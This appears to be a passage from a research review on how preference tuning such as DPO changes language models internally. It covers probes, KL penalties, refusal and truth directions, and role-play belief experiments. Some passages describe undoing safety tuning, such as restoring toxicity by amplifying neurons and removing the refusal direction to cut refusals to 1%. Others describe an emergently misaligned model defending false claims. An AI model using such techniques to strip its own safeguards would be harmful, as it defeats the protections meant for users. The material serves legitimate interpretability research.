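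They then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Parameters throughout the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Small changes in earlier layers together shifted x away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so those neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

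To restore the behaviour, they took the seven neurons most closely aligned with the probe and multiplied their key vectors by 10. For example, if DPO had reduced x · k from 2 to 0.2, this would bring it back to 2. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The toxic components could evidently still produce toxic text. But amplifying them tenfold might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, so the experiment does not establish that DPO worked by reducing their activation.

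Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested this directly in a later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They took four models without DPO and set selected neurons to the average activations they had after DPO. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
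|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to the toxic direction fell during DPO, more than half of the neurons in these blocks. Some push towards toxic words and became less active, while others push away from toxic words and became more active. Changing all four groups and no other neurons could reduce toxicity more than DPO did, because DPO also changed other neurons in ways that made the model more toxic.

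The correction keeps the finding that DPO left the toxic components in place, but it attributes DPO's effect to the combination of small shifts across most of the network rather than to turning off a few neurons.

Both papers suggest that DPO's built-in KL penalty is why the parameters moved so little, but neither varied the penalty weight. The penalty restricts output probabilities and does not directly limit parameters. A short training run or a low learning rate, as with SimPO, could also explain the small changes.

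### What carries over from the base model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through SFT or full post-training. The direction that separates true from false statements carried over almost unchanged. On all six datasets, a probe trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied to the instruction-tuned version had an accuracy within four percentage points of a probe trained on the tuned version. Steering the tuned model with the base model's direction also switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as steering with its own direction.

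The refusal direction changed much more. The instruction-tuned Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only lowered it to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The contrast was weaker in the SFT model, where adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues counted refusals by looking for openings such as "I can't", so they measured a change in typical refusal wording as well as in what the model does.

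Entropy neurons make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing how it ranks the tokens. One comparison found largely the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models, so it could not explain why post-trained models express more confidence. Confidence does seem to respond to the penalty weight. In *The Alignment Paradox*, lowering this weight (DPO's β) from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.370 to 0.389.

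The comparison by Du and colleagues does not isolate preference tuning, because their SFT and instruction-tuned versions of Llama were trained separately from the same base model. The OLMo developers publish a checkpoint after every training stage, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2-7B recalled information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 of 400 tests. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. A probe's accuracy at reading the same information from the activations rose from 79% to 95% during SFT and then levelled off. In the two models for which Laubrock had a checkpoint from each stage, answers about authorship also changed during SFT. As with political stances, the reference model for preference tuning may therefore already contain most of the change.

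Later training can still alter outputs without a visible internal change. When another OLMo model went through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, its recall fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a retrained probe showed no trend. The paper cautions that this does not prove the information stayed constant.

Reinforcement learning sometimes hardly changes a model's activations. In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the activations of checkpoints trained with the SimpleRL recipe had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models. For models trained to imitate another model's responses, the range was 0.79 to 0.96. The paper leaves the SimpleRL checkpoints out of its main analysis because they changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

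Values can also persist without a KL penalty. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten open-weight reward models and found that their scores differed along several dimensions of human value depending on which language model they started from. Further preference data did not easily remove these differences. The usual loss for reward models has no reference model, so it contains no term designed to preserve the original values.

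Some methods exaggerate how much tuning changes a model's internal representations. A crosscoder learns one set of features from two models' activations and identifies those that only one model has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) re-examined 3,176 features that an earlier kind of crosscoder had marked as unique to a chat model, and found that most were artefacts of that crosscoder's training loss.

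### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons varied the penalty weight, and no published study appears to have probed a model's values or intent before and after preference tuning at several weights. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) did vary the weight, and in one setting a heavier penalty was associated with less deception, but that result concerns the model's responses rather than its internal representations.

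Such a study could use the method from *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares algorithms by subtracting the activations at the end of one response from those at the end of another, where one response is preferred and the other rejected, and training a probe to predict which was subtracted from which. Researchers could apply this method to one algorithm at several values of β. The two responses would have to differ in stance but match in tone and length, or the probe might detect only style.

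*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) notes that activations can stay close to those of the pretrained model without preserving the information that matters for predicting preferences. Measuring how far the activations moved would not show whether that information remains, so the paper checks for it with a separate probe.

### Nearly equal outputs from different representations

A language model computes the probability of token y from its final activation vector, f(x), and a fixed vector for each token, u(y):

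$$p(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(f(x)\cdot u(y)\big)$$

If training doubles every f(x) and halves every u(y), the probabilities stay the same. More generally, a matching change to u can cancel any invertible linear change to f. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) points out that such paired changes do not affect a KL penalty, and reports that one model satisfied a second training loss by rescaling its activations in this way. Rescaling does not remove information, since a retrained linear probe can still recover it.

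Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if two models assign the same probabilities for every input, their final activations can differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the vectors f(x) and u(y) vary in every dimension. This guarantee does not extend to earlier layers, and it fails when the outputs are only close. The researchers prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their final activations.

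KL gives little weight to very unlikely tokens. Suppose the reference model gives "help" a probability of 0.9998, "hurt" 0.00019 and "harm" 0.00001, and the policy swaps the last two. The divergence is only 0.0005 nats, although "harm" is now 19 times as likely and "hurt" one-nineteenth as likely. The network may have to arrange its activations and token vectors quite differently to produce those probabilities.

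In Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues' *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), a different measure does give a guarantee. It compares logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, and a small logit distance ensures that the final activations are nearly related by a linear map. KL divergence limits this distance only weakly:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\ell-\ell'\|^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

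Here ℓ and ℓ′ are the two models' logits, and τ is a lower limit on every probability either model assigns. If τ is one in a billion, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a squared distance of about 17 billion, which is too large to be a practical limit.

The researchers then showed that the problem occurs in trained networks. They trained a teacher to recognise 33 kinds of bird in images, along with attributes such as the colour of the crest. They then trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for the kinds of bird. The table shows how accurately each network classified the birds, and how accurately a linear probe could read the attribute from its final activations.

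| Network | Kind of bird | Attribute, read by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained with KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained with a logit distance | 92% | 75% |

Guessing would give about 3% on the attribute, so the student trained with KL had lost nearly all the attribute information that a linear probe can use. It still matched the teacher on the main task.

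This is the clearest evidence that models with similar outputs can differ greatly internally, but it comes from image classifiers, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. The students also started from different random seeds. A policy normally starts as an exact copy of its reference model, which should make it more likely to keep that model's representations.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. They used either SFT or character training, which combines DPO on in-character responses with SFT on the character's descriptions of itself. They also made a version with emergent misalignment. They then used a probe to score false statements on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average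 true one gets 1. The false statements for the historical figures were claims that people of their time believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. The false statements for the misaligned model included denials of historical atrocities.

The researchers also put false claims in the models' own earlier turns. In one test, the user replied that many experts disagreed. In another, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

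| Training | Rise in the probe's truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figure, SFT | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Historical figure, character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last two kinds of model defended false claims at similar rates, but the truth score rose more than twice as much under emergent misalignment. Misalignment also rotated the truth direction to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, so the stability that Du and colleagues found does not hold for every kind of training. However, the models answered about different statements, and the researchers did not measure the KL divergence between the models. The experiment shows that models with different probe scores defended false claims at similar rates, which is weaker than showing nearly identical outputs from different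 representations.

### Why internal differences can matter

One could reply that intent matters only through behaviour. If two models produced the same outputs for every prompt, no user could be better off with one than the other. Sturgeon and colleagues take a similar view of belief. They use "belief" as shorthand, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

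The reply is sound for models that match on every prompt, but models that match on the training prompts may still differ on others. The SFT versions of historical figures show how much the choice of test matters. They answered in character 98.4% of the time when asked for their name, era and occupation, but defended only 14.2% of their beliefs when a user challenged them. Their low truth scores were a better guide to the second result than their answers about their identity.

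Internal measurements can also help predict the effects of training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used the activations of four base models to compute a vector for each of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models. They then trained copies of each model on one value at a time, using DPO or SFT, and measured how this changed the copies' choices on all 66. The more similar two values' vectors were, the more training on one tended to promote the other, with a correlation of 0.45. Similarity between written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05. Some of the useful information was available from text alone, since comparing example responses worked much better than comparing descriptions, though not as well as using activations.

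In Laubrock's experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its judgements of authorship on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. On the chat messages, the model's answers followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the base model. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on newspapers and textbooks would have seen only the improvement.
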